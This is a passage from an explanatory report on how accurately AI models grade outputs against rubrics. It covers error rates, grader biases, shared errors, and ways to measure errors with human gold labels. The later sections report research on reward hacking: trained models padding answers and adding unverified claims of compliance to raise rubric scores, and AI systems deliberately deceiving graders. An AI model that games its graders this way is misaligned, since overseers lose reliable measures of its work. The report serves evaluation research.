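RAND reports in its summary that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. On the harmful requests, for example, the error rate was 34.6% with the baseline, Prometheus, an older model trained specifically to grade, and 9.8% with GPT-4.1. The baselines also used single-rubric prompts, so the reduction mainly shows the value of a better model. The evidence for simplicity is in the table, which compares different designs using the same model.

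#### The pilot with non-experts

Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with people without special training in the subject. Three administrative assistants each graded 47 essays, and three research assistants each graded all 48 biology answers. After adjusting for differences between individual graders, the model's error was 3 points lower than the humans' on the essays, which was statistically significant, and 1.5 points lower on the biology answers, which was not statistically significant.

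Three people per task are too few to show much about non-experts in general. The researchers calculated that the essay pilot was too small to detect a 3-point difference reliably. The cost difference is clearer, since the model was more than a thousand times cheaper.

#### Why the simple design did well

Large models can handle many requirements in one prompt, but smaller models often did better when grading one item at a time. On biology answers, grading items separately cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly worse.

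Another possible explanation is that two of the elaborate designs learned from artificial examples. Expert scores were scarce, so one model wrote practice answers and another scored them. RAND used these scored answers to weight the criteria and revise the DSPy prompts. A grader tuned this way can get better at scoring artificial answers but worse at scoring real ones.

Rewriting the rubric can also add noise, and the experts had scored the work with the original. On the harmful requests, four of the five models had errors between 43.6% and 43.7% with the rewritten rubric. Such different models are unlikely to have such similar errors by chance, so that rewrite was probably faulty. This makes the result weaker evidence against rewriting in general.

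### The case for a more elaborate pipeline

RULERS involves many more steps than grading with a single rubric, and it agreed much more closely with human scores on student essays. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, agreement rose from 0.46 to 0.71 on a version of kappa that counts a two-point error four times as much as a one-point error.

Unlike RAND's designs, RULERS had 200 essays scored by humans. Its last step uses them to learn how the grader's checklist results correspond to human marks, so it can correct a grader that is consistently too strict. When Hong and colleagues applied the same correction to the simple grader, its agreement rose to 0.54. They attribute the remaining gap of 0.17 to the checklist and evidence.

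However, the comparison is not quite even, because the correction for the simple grader used only its final score, while the correction for RULERS also used the essay's length and the grader's confidence. If human raters tend to reward longer essays, some of the gap may come from length. RULERS also used more than three times as many tokens per essay. On a set of summaries graded by Llama models, a plain checklist did better than RULERS.

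Both studies measured how close a grader's overall score came to a human's, but a grader can do well on that measure and still miss a particular error. In the headphones rubric, a grader that overlooks the goodwill refund but judges everything else correctly gives 11/11 instead of 3/11. If that were its only mistake in a hundred replies, its average error would be under 1%. The shop would need the separate verdict on the refund criterion to find the mistake.

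## How often do model graders get a criterion wrong?

Recent studies have found that model graders get about 3% to 30% of criteria wrong, depending on the work being graded, the grader and how the human graders read the rubric. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measures these errors with RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 items that each pair one AI output with one criterion.

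In 1,615 of the items, the output is a research report averaging about 7,100 tokens. In the other 843, it is the transcript of a coding agent, which averages about 49,400 tokens and includes tool calls, failed attempts and repairs. The researchers took the criteria from existing benchmarks and removed about 6% as ambiguous or impossible to check, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information that gave no date.

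Hired annotators and a separate internal group each labeled the whole benchmark. They agreed on 90.4% of the items, with a kappa of 0.808, and the researchers resolved the disagreements by rechecking the evidence.

In the coding part, 698 criteria were met and only 145 were unmet. As with HealthBench, plain accuracy would flatter a grader that always answered "met", so the benchmark uses balanced accuracy:

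balanced accuracy = (share of met criteria marked met + share of unmet criteria marked unmet) ÷ 2

A grader that always answers "met" gets every met criterion right and every unmet one wrong, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. Peng and colleagues calculated this score for four categories of criteria in each domain and averaged the four. The table shows six of the 18 models they tested, with the two human groups for comparison.

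| Grader | Research reports | Weakest category | Coding transcripts | Weakest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | Numbers and facts (93.8) | 86.5 | Planning (83.7) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | Numbers (90.4) | 84.3 | Planning (81.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | Facts (90.3) | 85.0 | Tool use (81.8) |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | Logic (86.4) | 89.4 | Requested task (86.4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4 | Numbers (85.0) | 83.0 | Tool use (72.1) |
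| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | Logic (83.9) | 71.6 | Rules (66.8) |
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | – | 94.8 | – |
| Internal group | 93.6 | – | 86.2 | – |

The two human groups average 94.49 on reports and 90.50 on coding, and by these averages the best models look about as good as people. The two groups' coding scores were far apart, however. GPT-5.4 did better than the internal group and about five points worse than the hired annotators. The comparison also favors the humans, because any label that both groups chose became the gold label.

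Across all the models, the hardest criteria for reports were about logic and facts, and the hardest for coding were about tool use and rules. A grader judging tool use may have to check every relevant call in a very long transcript. Individual models differ from this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much worse on tool use than on anything else, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on tool use than on any other coding category.

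### Partial evidence and invented requirements

Peng and colleagues read the leading models' wrong verdicts and found two main patterns. One is partial satisfaction, in which the grader marks a criterion as met when the output satisfies only part of it. In the headphones example, a grader would make this mistake by marking "Says no refund or credit is due" as met for a reply that rules out only the refund.

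In a simplified version of a real case, a user asks a coding assistant to paste a secret key from a file. The assistant refuses, but quotes the hidden rule that forbids sharing the key. The criterion prohibits the assistant from revealing its hidden instructions. The grader wrongly marks the criterion as met because the assistant kept the key secret.

The other pattern is requirement expansion, in which the grader adds a requirement that isn't in the criterion. This leads to false rejections, whereas partial satisfaction leads to false acceptances. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected a report that described a filter for copied code because the report didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.

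The same model can be strict with one kind of work and permissive with another. GPT-5.4 was strict with coding transcripts, where it often treated optional steps as required, but more permissive with reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was permissive with transcripts and strict with reports.

The three leading models mostly made different mistakes. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding, which is still more than chance would produce. If two graders each erred independently on 10% of items, they would share only about 5% of their combined errors.

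### Prompt wording, batching and voting

The researchers also tested three common ways of changing a grader's setup, using six models and a fifth of the benchmark.

A strict prompt, which required explicit and complete evidence, raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding transcripts by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A flexible prompt, which required the grader to accept equivalent wording, lowered five of the six coding scores. On reports, neither prompt changed any score by more than four points. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to prompt wording, but Kimi K2.6 was the strongest of the six on coding.

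Small changes in these coding scores mean little. A fifth of the coding items is about 169, and about 29 of those would be unmet if the labels divide as they do in the full benchmark. The planning category would then have only about three unmet criteria, and a different verdict on one of them would change the overall score by about four points.

Batching, or asking about several criteria in one call, had small and mixed effects on reports but sharply lowered the coding scores. Every model did worse with four or five criteria per call, and GLM-5.1 lost 35.4 points with five.

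Dücker and colleagues found that judging more criteria at once barely reduced accuracy on the banking tasks. Their grader's F1 for unmet criteria stayed between 0.858 and 0.880 whether it judged four criteria at a time or 64. The best result came from judging 16 at a time, which cost about a third as much as judging four at a time. The results may differ from RuVerBench's because this grader is an agent that opens files as it needs them, while the RuVerBench graders had to find everything in one long prompt.

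Taking a majority vote over repeated calls to the same model improved most scores, by up to 4.5 points on coding and 1.2 on reports. Most of the gain came from the first three to five votes. But voting helps only when a single call is usually right. If a grader judges a criterion correctly 30% of the time, a majority of three independent calls is right 22% of the time.

GPT-OSS-120B was usually right on about 80% of the coding criteria and usually wrong on the rest. Using three votes raised its score by 0.6 points, but using nine lowered it by 3.6, because the extra votes made errors more likely on the criteria it usually got wrong.

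### Results since June 2026

Several companies have released newer models since RuVerBench tested theirs. Later studies on other kinds of work found very different error rates.

In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three attorneys and three models judge 341 criteria for AI-written answers to legal questions. *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a test of agents that work from written instructions called skills, compares GPT-5.5's judgments with human ones on 941 decisions. The table also includes results from two studies discussed earlier. It shows the raw share of verdicts that differ from the human label, so the figures aren't directly comparable with balanced accuracy.

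| Study | Work graded | Grader | Verdicts that differ from the human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SkillForgeBench* | Agents' work on tasks | GPT-5.5 | 3.4–3.6% |
| Dücker and colleagues | Banking spreadsheets and slides | Gemini 3 Flash | 9.2% |
| Drozdov and colleagues | Legal research | GPT-5.4 | 12.6% |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Students' chemistry answers | Three fast models | 21–24% |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Chatbot replies about health | Three fast models | 20–30% |

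Some of the newest graders have the highest error rates, so the age of the model can't explain the differences. The labels probably explain part of them. OpenAI's comparison for HealthBench showed that physicians often disagree about the health replies, and the chemistry graders seem to have followed conventions that their rubric doesn't state.

The attorneys agreed with one another on 83.4% of the legal criteria, while GPT-5.4 agreed with their majority on 87.4%. This doesn't show that the model is a better judge than an attorney, because the majority view of three attorneys varies less than any one attorney's view and is therefore easier to agree with.

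The error rate also depends on the type of check. In the banking study, the grader erred on 4.8% of criteria about whether a stated figure is correct, 15.4% of those that require tracing a value between files or sheets, and 16.1% of those about visual presentation. The error rate depends on what the grader can inspect, too. On a separate set of personal tasks, such as managing a calendar, the same grader, which could query the tools the agent had used, erred on 5.3% of criteria. A grader that worked from an exported snapshot erred on 21.8%.

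A newer model isn't always a better grader. In the banking study, GPT-6.1-Sol had an F1 of 0.849, below GPT-5.4's 0.892. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.895, above Gemini 3 Flash's 0.864, but cost about five times as much.

### Student answers and student code

Model graders match human labels less often when they have more labels to choose from. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, graded short answers to science questions. With two labels, correct and incorrect, it matched the human label 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. With five labels, it matched 57% of the time, with a kappa of 0.34.

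The researchers call the two-label result "strong", but the grader was wrong about one answer in four. The five labels include "contradictory", "irrelevant" and "non-domain", which are separate categories rather than points on a scale from bad to good, so the study mainly shows that sorting answers into more categories is harder.

The grader was generally more lenient than the humans, and it often labeled irrelevant answers as partially correct. When the researchers replaced students' answers with the word "solution", the grader gave full or partial credit 9.6% of the time. In one case, it praised the student for an explanation it had apparently built from the reference answer.

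In *One Workflow to Grade Them All* (2026), Chandarana and Ramachandra of Codio, a platform for programming courses, compared a model grader with automatic tests on 14,000 student submissions to 70 Python exercises. Claude Sonnet 3.7 turned each exercise's tests into a rubric, then applied the rubric by reading the students' code. It agreed with the tests on 96% of 40,956 criteria.

The model wrongly passed criteria far more often than it wrongly failed them. It passed 1,378 of the 12,703 criteria that the tests had failed (10.8%) and failed 247 of the 28,253 that the tests had passed (0.9%). Its balanced accuracy was about 94%.

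The 10.8% may differ from the model's false acceptance rate because the gold labels came from the tests. Chandarana and Ramachandra suggest that the tests may have rejected valid solutions, the generated rubric may have left out a requirement, or the model may have missed a bug, but they didn't measure how often each occurred. The exercises were also introductory and had a sample solution available, so the result is weak evidence about grading large programs.

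### Consistency and accuracy

A grader that marks every criterion as met is perfectly consistent, and two such graders always agree, even when they are wrong. Researchers still often report consistency, partly because they can measure it without gold labels.

Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently models grade in two ways for *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark for coding agents from the data company Scale AI. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the same 30 answers five times, and all five verdicts matched on 99.2% of 510 criteria. Three newer models graded 1,306 criteria, and the kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.739 to 0.837.

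The 99.2% shows that Opus 4.5's verdicts contain little random variation. If it misreads a criterion, it will probably misread it all five times. Agreement between different models is slightly better evidence that a verdict is correct because they may misread different things, but they can also misread a criterion in the same way.

The researchers also compared 200 verdicts with human ones. Kappa was 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Opus 4.5, which they chose as the benchmark's grader. If met and unmet criteria were about equally common, a kappa of 0.88 means Opus 4.5 differed from the humans on about 6% of criteria. It rarely gave different verdicts on the same criterion, so most of those differences would recur on a second run. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 also wrote the answers being graded, so each was partly grading its own work.

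The two runs of GPT-5.5 in *SkillForgeBench* can be used to separate repeated errors from random ones. They differed from the human judgments on 3.61% and 3.40% of decisions, and from each other on 3.29%. If each decision has only two possible values, exactly one run is wrong wherever they differ, so both runs were wrong on about 1.9% of decisions. About half of each run's errors were therefore repeated in the other run, and comparing the two runs would not reveal them.

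In the short-answer study, Deng and colleagues ran the grader ten times on each answer. Their strictest setting kept only the answers for which all ten verdicts were the same. With two labels, it kept 85.6% of the answers, and the grader was still wrong on 18.9% of those.

Making graders more consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, grade news summaries. An editor model then rewrote the parts of the rubric that had caused the most disagreement. Agreement among the graders rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, the rewriting had no clear effect on either measure.

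A more consistent grader can be a worse one. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score in all its runs more often than Qwen2.5-7B (97.3% against 92.3%), but its scores matched human ratings less well. Both are small, old models.

### How errors add up

Suppose an output must meet ten required criteria, and the grader judges each one correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. A perfect output passes only if the grader makes no mistakes at all:

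0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

The grader therefore rejects about two perfect outputs in three. The table shows the chance that a perfect output passes with other numbers.

| Accuracy per criterion | 5 criteria | 10 criteria | 20 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

An output that misses one of the ten criteria passes only if the grader overlooks that fault and judges the other nine correctly, which happens about 4% of the time (0.1 × 0.9⁹). Requiring an output to meet every criterion therefore makes an imperfect grader very strict, and the reported pass rate will usually be too low.

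Only false rejections can fail a perfect output, so two graders with the same overall accuracy can do so at different rates. In the legal study, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both agreed with the attorneys on 87.4% of criteria. But GPT-5.4 rejected about 10% of the criteria the attorneys passed, and Gemini rejected about 14%. With ten criteria and independent errors, a perfect answer would pass 34% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 21% with Gemini. Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 partly because its errors were more balanced.

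#### Weighted averages

A weighted average reduces the effect of a wrong verdict because each verdict determines only part of the score. With ten equally weighted criteria and a grader that is 90% accurate on each, a perfect output scores 90% on average. If the pass mark is 80%, it passes 93% of the time.

The disadvantage is that flawed outputs also pass. An output that misses one criterion scores 82% on average and reaches the pass mark 79% of the time. That may be acceptable if the output omits a courtesy, but not if it promises a forbidden refund.

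When criteria have unequal weights, some grading errors change the score much more than others. In the headphones rubric, wrongly failing a perfect reply on courtesy lowers its score by one point out of 11, while wrongly marking it as containing a forbidden promise lowers its score by eight.

Long rubrics almost require some form of averaging across criteria. The banking rubrics have a median of 104 criteria, and the grader in the earlier example wrongly rejected about 7% of the criteria that humans had marked as met. If its errors were independent and an output had to meet every criterion to pass, fewer than one in a thousand perfect outputs would pass.

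#### When errors aren't independent

Errors often have a common cause. A grader that misreads the return policy may misjudge the criteria for the refund, the deadline and the reason in the same reply. In the extreme case, it judges all ten criteria correctly for 90% of outputs and all ten incorrectly for the rest. Its accuracy per criterion is still 90%, but a perfect output now passes 90% of the time, instead of the 35% expected if errors were independent. Averaging helps less here, because the grader gives one perfect output in ten a score of zero.

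The errors can also all fall on one criterion. If the grader always rejects one of the ten criteria and judges the other nine correctly, it again gets 90% of its judgments right on perfect outputs, but no perfect output passes.

The verdict on a whole output can be about as accurate as the verdicts on single criteria. The 45 answers in the legal study averaged between seven and eight criteria each, so if GPT-5.4's errors had been independent, it would have failed roughly half of the fully correct answers. But its overall pass-or-fail verdict matched the attorneys' majority on 86.7% of the answers. Some of its errors probably fell on the same answers, and an answer with several faults still fails if the grader misses one.

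## Which wrong answers do model graders tend to accept?

Model graders usually lower the score when an answer states the opposite of what it should. They are much more likely to accept padding, answers that almost meet a criterion, and mistakes they would make themselves.

### Damaging answers and grading them again

In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu took answers that model graders had already scored from HealthBench and from WildBench, a benchmark of general requests. They reversed the meaning of sentences, deleted parts at random or added irrelevant text, then graded the answers again.

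Scores fell quickly as the share of reversed sentences grew, with a slope of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Graders often didn't penalize irrelevant text. In many cases, it had to affect more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by 25%.

The rubrics probably explain much of this difference, because most criteria check whether an answer contains something. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) classified 12,956 criteria from rubrics used in training and found that such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight. On HealthBench they carried 76.1%. Suppose the assistant gives a perfect reply about the headphones and then adds three paragraphs on the history of headphones. A grader that applies the rubric correctly will still give it 11/11, because it meets every positive criterion.

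A plausible wrong answer may contain only one wrong sentence, so the result for reversed sentences offers limited reassurance. When Farrow and colleagues inserted a single error into each HealthBench answer, the most common outcome was an unchanged score.

A weak grader can give the same verdict even after the answer or the criterion is reversed. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small and old model, pairs of answers in which one was written to meet a HealthBench criterion and the other to violate it. Its verdict changed as it should have in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When the researchers kept the answer and reversed the criterion, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. A second small model wrote the test answers and the reversed criteria, so some of the failures may come from badly made pairs,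 although the researchers checked the pairs.

### Answers that almost meet a criterion

Mahmoud and colleagues also looked at which unmet criteria graders accept. They collected 53,447 cases in which a grader marked a criterion as met but three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) all disagreed. GPT-5.4 then described what went wrong in each case, and the researchers grouped the descriptions. The examples in the table are from the headphones task.

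| What the grader accepted | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a criterion with several parts | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the limit and the purchase date, but the reply gives only the limit. |
| Something the answer only implies | 34.6% | The criterion asks for the 14-day limit, but the reply is "I'm afraid you've left it too late." |
| A related claim in place of the required one | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the limit on opened items, but the reply gives the one for unopened items. |

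GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, but each type of error made up nearly the same share of the total for both models. This suggests that a better grader makes the same kinds of errors less often.

### Length, position and confident claims

Model graders can favor longer answers, answers in a particular position, and their own answers. Rao and Callison-Burch trace these well-known biases to a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the move to rubrics as a way to reduce surface-level biases.

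An answer's position matters mainly when a grader compares two answers, because swapping their order can change the winner. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) ran each comparison in both orders and counted it as a tie if the winners differed. Grading one answer at a time against a rubric avoids this problem.

Rubrics can give longer answers an advantage, and they don't remove the one that length already has. A longer answer has more chances to include something on the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that longer answers with more claims met more of the criteria for including content, but no more of the criteria for being correct or avoiding something.

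Long answers often contain more information, so it is hard to tell whether a grader that prefers them favors length itself. *BabelJudge* (2026) separates length from information by repeating sentences from an answer. The padded version is longer but has no new information, so a grader that prefers it is rewarding length alone.

A confident style can also raise a score if the grader treats an answer's claims about itself as evidence. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes models that learned in training to add statements that their answers were correct or met the rubric. The scores fell when the researchers regraded those answers with instructions not to reward such statements alone. The shop's assistant could likewise get a higher score by adding "I've checked this against our returns policy" to its refund promise. Requiring the grader to quote the sentence in the answer that gives the 14-day limit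 would show that the limit is missing.

People and AI systems can also deliberately deceive graders, and *RubricArmor* (2026) notes that researchers have begun to test rubrics against answers designed to deceive.

### Graders and their own answers

Pombal and colleagues tested whether rubrics stop graders from favoring their own outputs. They used criteria that code can check, such as whether a text contains commas or a program passes a unit test. For the criteria that an output had failed, they measured how often each grader passed it anyway. They then divided each grader's rate for its own outputs by its rate for unrelated models' outputs, so a ratio of 1 means the grader treats them alike.

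On programming problems, most of the 12 graders had a ratio significantly above 1. It was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall, but its few errors were heavily concentrated on its own programs. On simple writing instructions, 11 of the 12 graders had a ratio above 1, but only two of the differences were statistically significant.

GPT-5 is a strong programmer, so its mistakes may just be harder to spot. To test this, the researchers compared programs that were about equally hard to grade. GPT-5's ratio was still 14 to 15 for the hardest programs and about 7 for somewhat easier ones. But they measured difficulty by averaging over all 12 graders. Even if the other graders easily find a mistake, GPT-5 might miss it because it misreads the problem in the same way as when it wrote the program, which would be a gap in knowledge rather than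 favoritism.

Code can't check the verdicts on HealthBench, so the researchers compared each grader's verdicts with the majority vote of five models. GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of about four points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. The Llama models showed no strong preference for their own answers. Epoch AI has also found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

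A 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues linked self-preference to a model's ability to recognize its own text. Pombal and colleagues found the same link and also linked self-preference to the length of the output. How predictable the text was to the grader mattered less.

Graders favored their own answers much more when comparing two answers than when applying a rubric. A vote among graders from five model families reduced this self-preference further but did not eliminate it. Graders also favor answers from related models, so a shop can avoid the most direct form of the bias by choosing a grader from a different family than its assistant.

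### What a grader doesn't know

Without a reference answer, a grader has to work out for itself what is correct. In this case, *VerifyBench* (2025) prompts the grader to analyze a math problem and decide whether the solution is right. If the solution contains a mistake the grader would also have made, the grader will probably accept the solution.

A grader that has a reference answer mostly has to compare it with the model's answer. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, GPT-5 judged whether models' answers matched the correct ones. On 70,431 answers that fixed rules could also grade, GPT-5 agreed with the rules 99.31% of the time. It was too lenient in 0.50% of cases and too strict in 0.19%. These answers were whole numbers, so GPT-5 only had to recognize matches such as "35" and "the answer is 35".

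The grader also has to follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), which studies errors caused by graders' own knowledge, defines an ideal grader as one that bases its verdict on the reference it receives. A task-specific rubric can also give the grader facts, as some criteria in Farrow and colleagues' medical test did by checking for particular facts.

#### Incomplete references

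A list of reference answers may omit some correct ones. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied this with short factual questions in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*. Of 624 answers, a grader that saw only the references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. On 26 correct answers that had been marked wrong using the references, such graders gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1. Graders that also received facts from a search gave those answers 0.65 to 0.78.

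The researchers then built a grader that accepts answers that match the references and checks the rest against facts found on Wikipedia. The search reduced false rejections but not false acceptances. On new questions, the grader deducted an average of 0.08 points from correct answers, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for three graders that used only the references. It gave wrong answers an average of 0.07 points, about the same as two of those graders and more than the third, which gave 0.03.

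An incomplete record can also lead graders to accept wrong answers. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether graders notice that an answer cites an outdated document, using 48 technical standards for the internet that newer ones had replaced. The grader saw the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new standards, but no statement that one had replaced the other. In some runs it also saw a line from a record of which documents were still in force.

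With a correct record, the graders caught nearly every outdated citation, as a simple database lookup would. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated documents as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 citations each grader caught.

| Grader | With the documents only | With the documents and the faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
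| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

All four graders did worse with the extra information. They had the evidence to catch most of these errors but usually passed the answer without comment. Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" did not help. A warning that the record was incomplete helped every grader except Gemma catch most of the errors it had started to miss, but it also brought back false alarms about documents that were still valid.

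This test covers only one kind of error, but many companies keep records like these. If the shop shortens its return period without updating the policy in the grader's prompt, the grader may pass replies based on the old rule, even if the customer's messages mention the new one.

### Why a vote among graders helps little

A comparison that Rao and Callison-Burch ran in September and October 2026 suggests that even graders of very different design make many of the same mistakes. Adding more graders may therefore leave many of the gaps in one grader's knowledge unfilled.

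The two decision models tested, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation. The language models compared with them cost 16 to 357 times as much, but each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. The language models repeated most of the confident errors of both decision models. When Decider was confidently wrong, they gave the same wrong answer in 86.5% of cases, while independent errors would have matched in about 48%. More expensive language models from the same companies also repeated most of these errors.

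Shared errors limit how much a majority vote can improve accuracy. Suppose three graders each judge 10% of criteria wrongly, and all three make the same mistake on 6% of criteria. If their other errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 6.5% of the time, compared with 2.8% if all their errors were independent. Adding more graders with the same shared errors can't bring the majority's error rate below 6%.

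The researchers also simulated an arrangement in which a decision model handles the cases where it is confident and a language model handles the rest. The pair can be more accurate than the language model alone only if the decision model is right on some cases that the language model gets wrong, and there were few such cases with Jev. The arrangement mainly saved money. With the fast language models, it beat the best single grader by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold in hindsight.

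Rao and Callison-Burch can't tell why the errors overlap. The graders may share habits from similar training data, read criteria too literally, or lack conventions that the human raters followed. On six of the seven datasets with graded scales, Jev and the language models scored work lower than people did, so many of the shared errors there were probably scores that were too low rather than too high.

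Graders' mistakes may overlap less on other tasks. The three leading graders in Peng and colleagues' study mostly made different mistakes, so a vote among them could help more.

### Training against a rubric

When developers use a rubric for training, the model typically writes several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If the grader accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the model learns to give that kind more often, which researchers call reward hacking.

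Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and counted how many the panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

| Training grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
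| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

Before training, false acceptances made up only about 10% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on medical answers, though this figure has a different denominator from those in the table. The medical model's score on HealthBench, which the researchers used as an outside check, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A grader can therefore seem acceptable on a fixed set of answers and still be a poor guide for training.

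#### Higher scores, worse answers

The stronger grader solved only part of the problem. The panel's models compared answers from before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. When given the medical rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

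This can't be mainly a failure to apply the rubric, because the same three models gave both sets of verdicts. The rubric rewarded adding content and barely penalized errors or padding. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) also found that some aspects of quality get steadily worse while the total rubric score rises.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up rubric points. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured two scores on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. The last row of the table shows the researchers' proposed remedy.

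| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Answers were four times as long after training on the sum. The model responded to "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text.

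The researchers found the incentive for this before any training by editing answers to 300 clinical cases and grading them again. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it. A model could therefore omit the most important advice and more than make up the lost points by naming items without discussing them.

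The damage did not appear on every task, as two graders without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model on writing tasks. A model, not a clinician, also judged the medical answers in this study.

#### What reduces the damage

In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, using the stronger grader cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 points in science, on the same seven-point scale.

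*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some rubric criteria at each training step, so the model never trains on exactly the same rubric twice. It also regrades answers every 20 steps with a stronger grader from another model family to detect reward hacking. If the training grader's score keeps rising while the stronger grader's falls, the model is learning to raise its training score without improving its answers.

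A rubric can also become too easy. In *OPD Before RL*, for 41.2% of prompts, one trained model got full marks on all eight of its answers. Because those answers all scored the same, the model couldn't learn from the rubric which was best.

The grouped criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* work like small sets of blocking criteria. The model earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Grouping the criteria recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost in training and kept the gain in coverage. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of those points, so most of the harm didn't come from length alone.

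## How can a grader's errors be measured and corrected?

Measuring a grader's errors requires qualified people to judge some of the same outputs, because the grader's verdicts alone don't show how many are wrong. Comparing those verdicts with the people's judgments, called gold labels, gives an estimate of how often the grader accepts bad outputs and rejects good ones. Evaluators can then use these error rates to correct the grader's pass rate.

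### Building a set of gold labels

The shop should pick the replies to label at random from those its assistant actually sent. Errors made up for testing may be easier to spot, which would make the grader look better than it is. Anthropic suggests starting a test suite with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. Developers can use such a set to find out what goes wrong, but not to estimate how often.

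If 90% of replies are good, a random sample of 100 will include only about ten bad ones. A grader that catches eight of those ten could have a true catch rate from about 44% to 97%. To collect 30 bad replies, the returns manager would have to label about 300.

A reviewer can find bad replies faster by labeling extra ones that the grader failed, but those are the errors the grader caught. Including them overstates the share of errors it catches unless she weights the passed and failed groups by their size. Suppose the grader passes 900 of 1,000 replies and fails 100. The reviewer labels 100 from each group and finds 5 bad replies among the passed ones and 60 among the failed ones. The grader seems to have caught 60 of 65 bad replies, or 92%. But the 5 came from a ninth of the passed replies, so they represent about 45 bad replies in that group. The grader therefore caught about 60 of 105,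 or 57%.

At least two people should label each output without seeing the grader's verdict or each other's. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and a task that doesn't meet this standard needs rewriting. If the labelers disagree, they can recheck the policy together or ask a senior colleague to decide, as the investment bankers' reviewer did.

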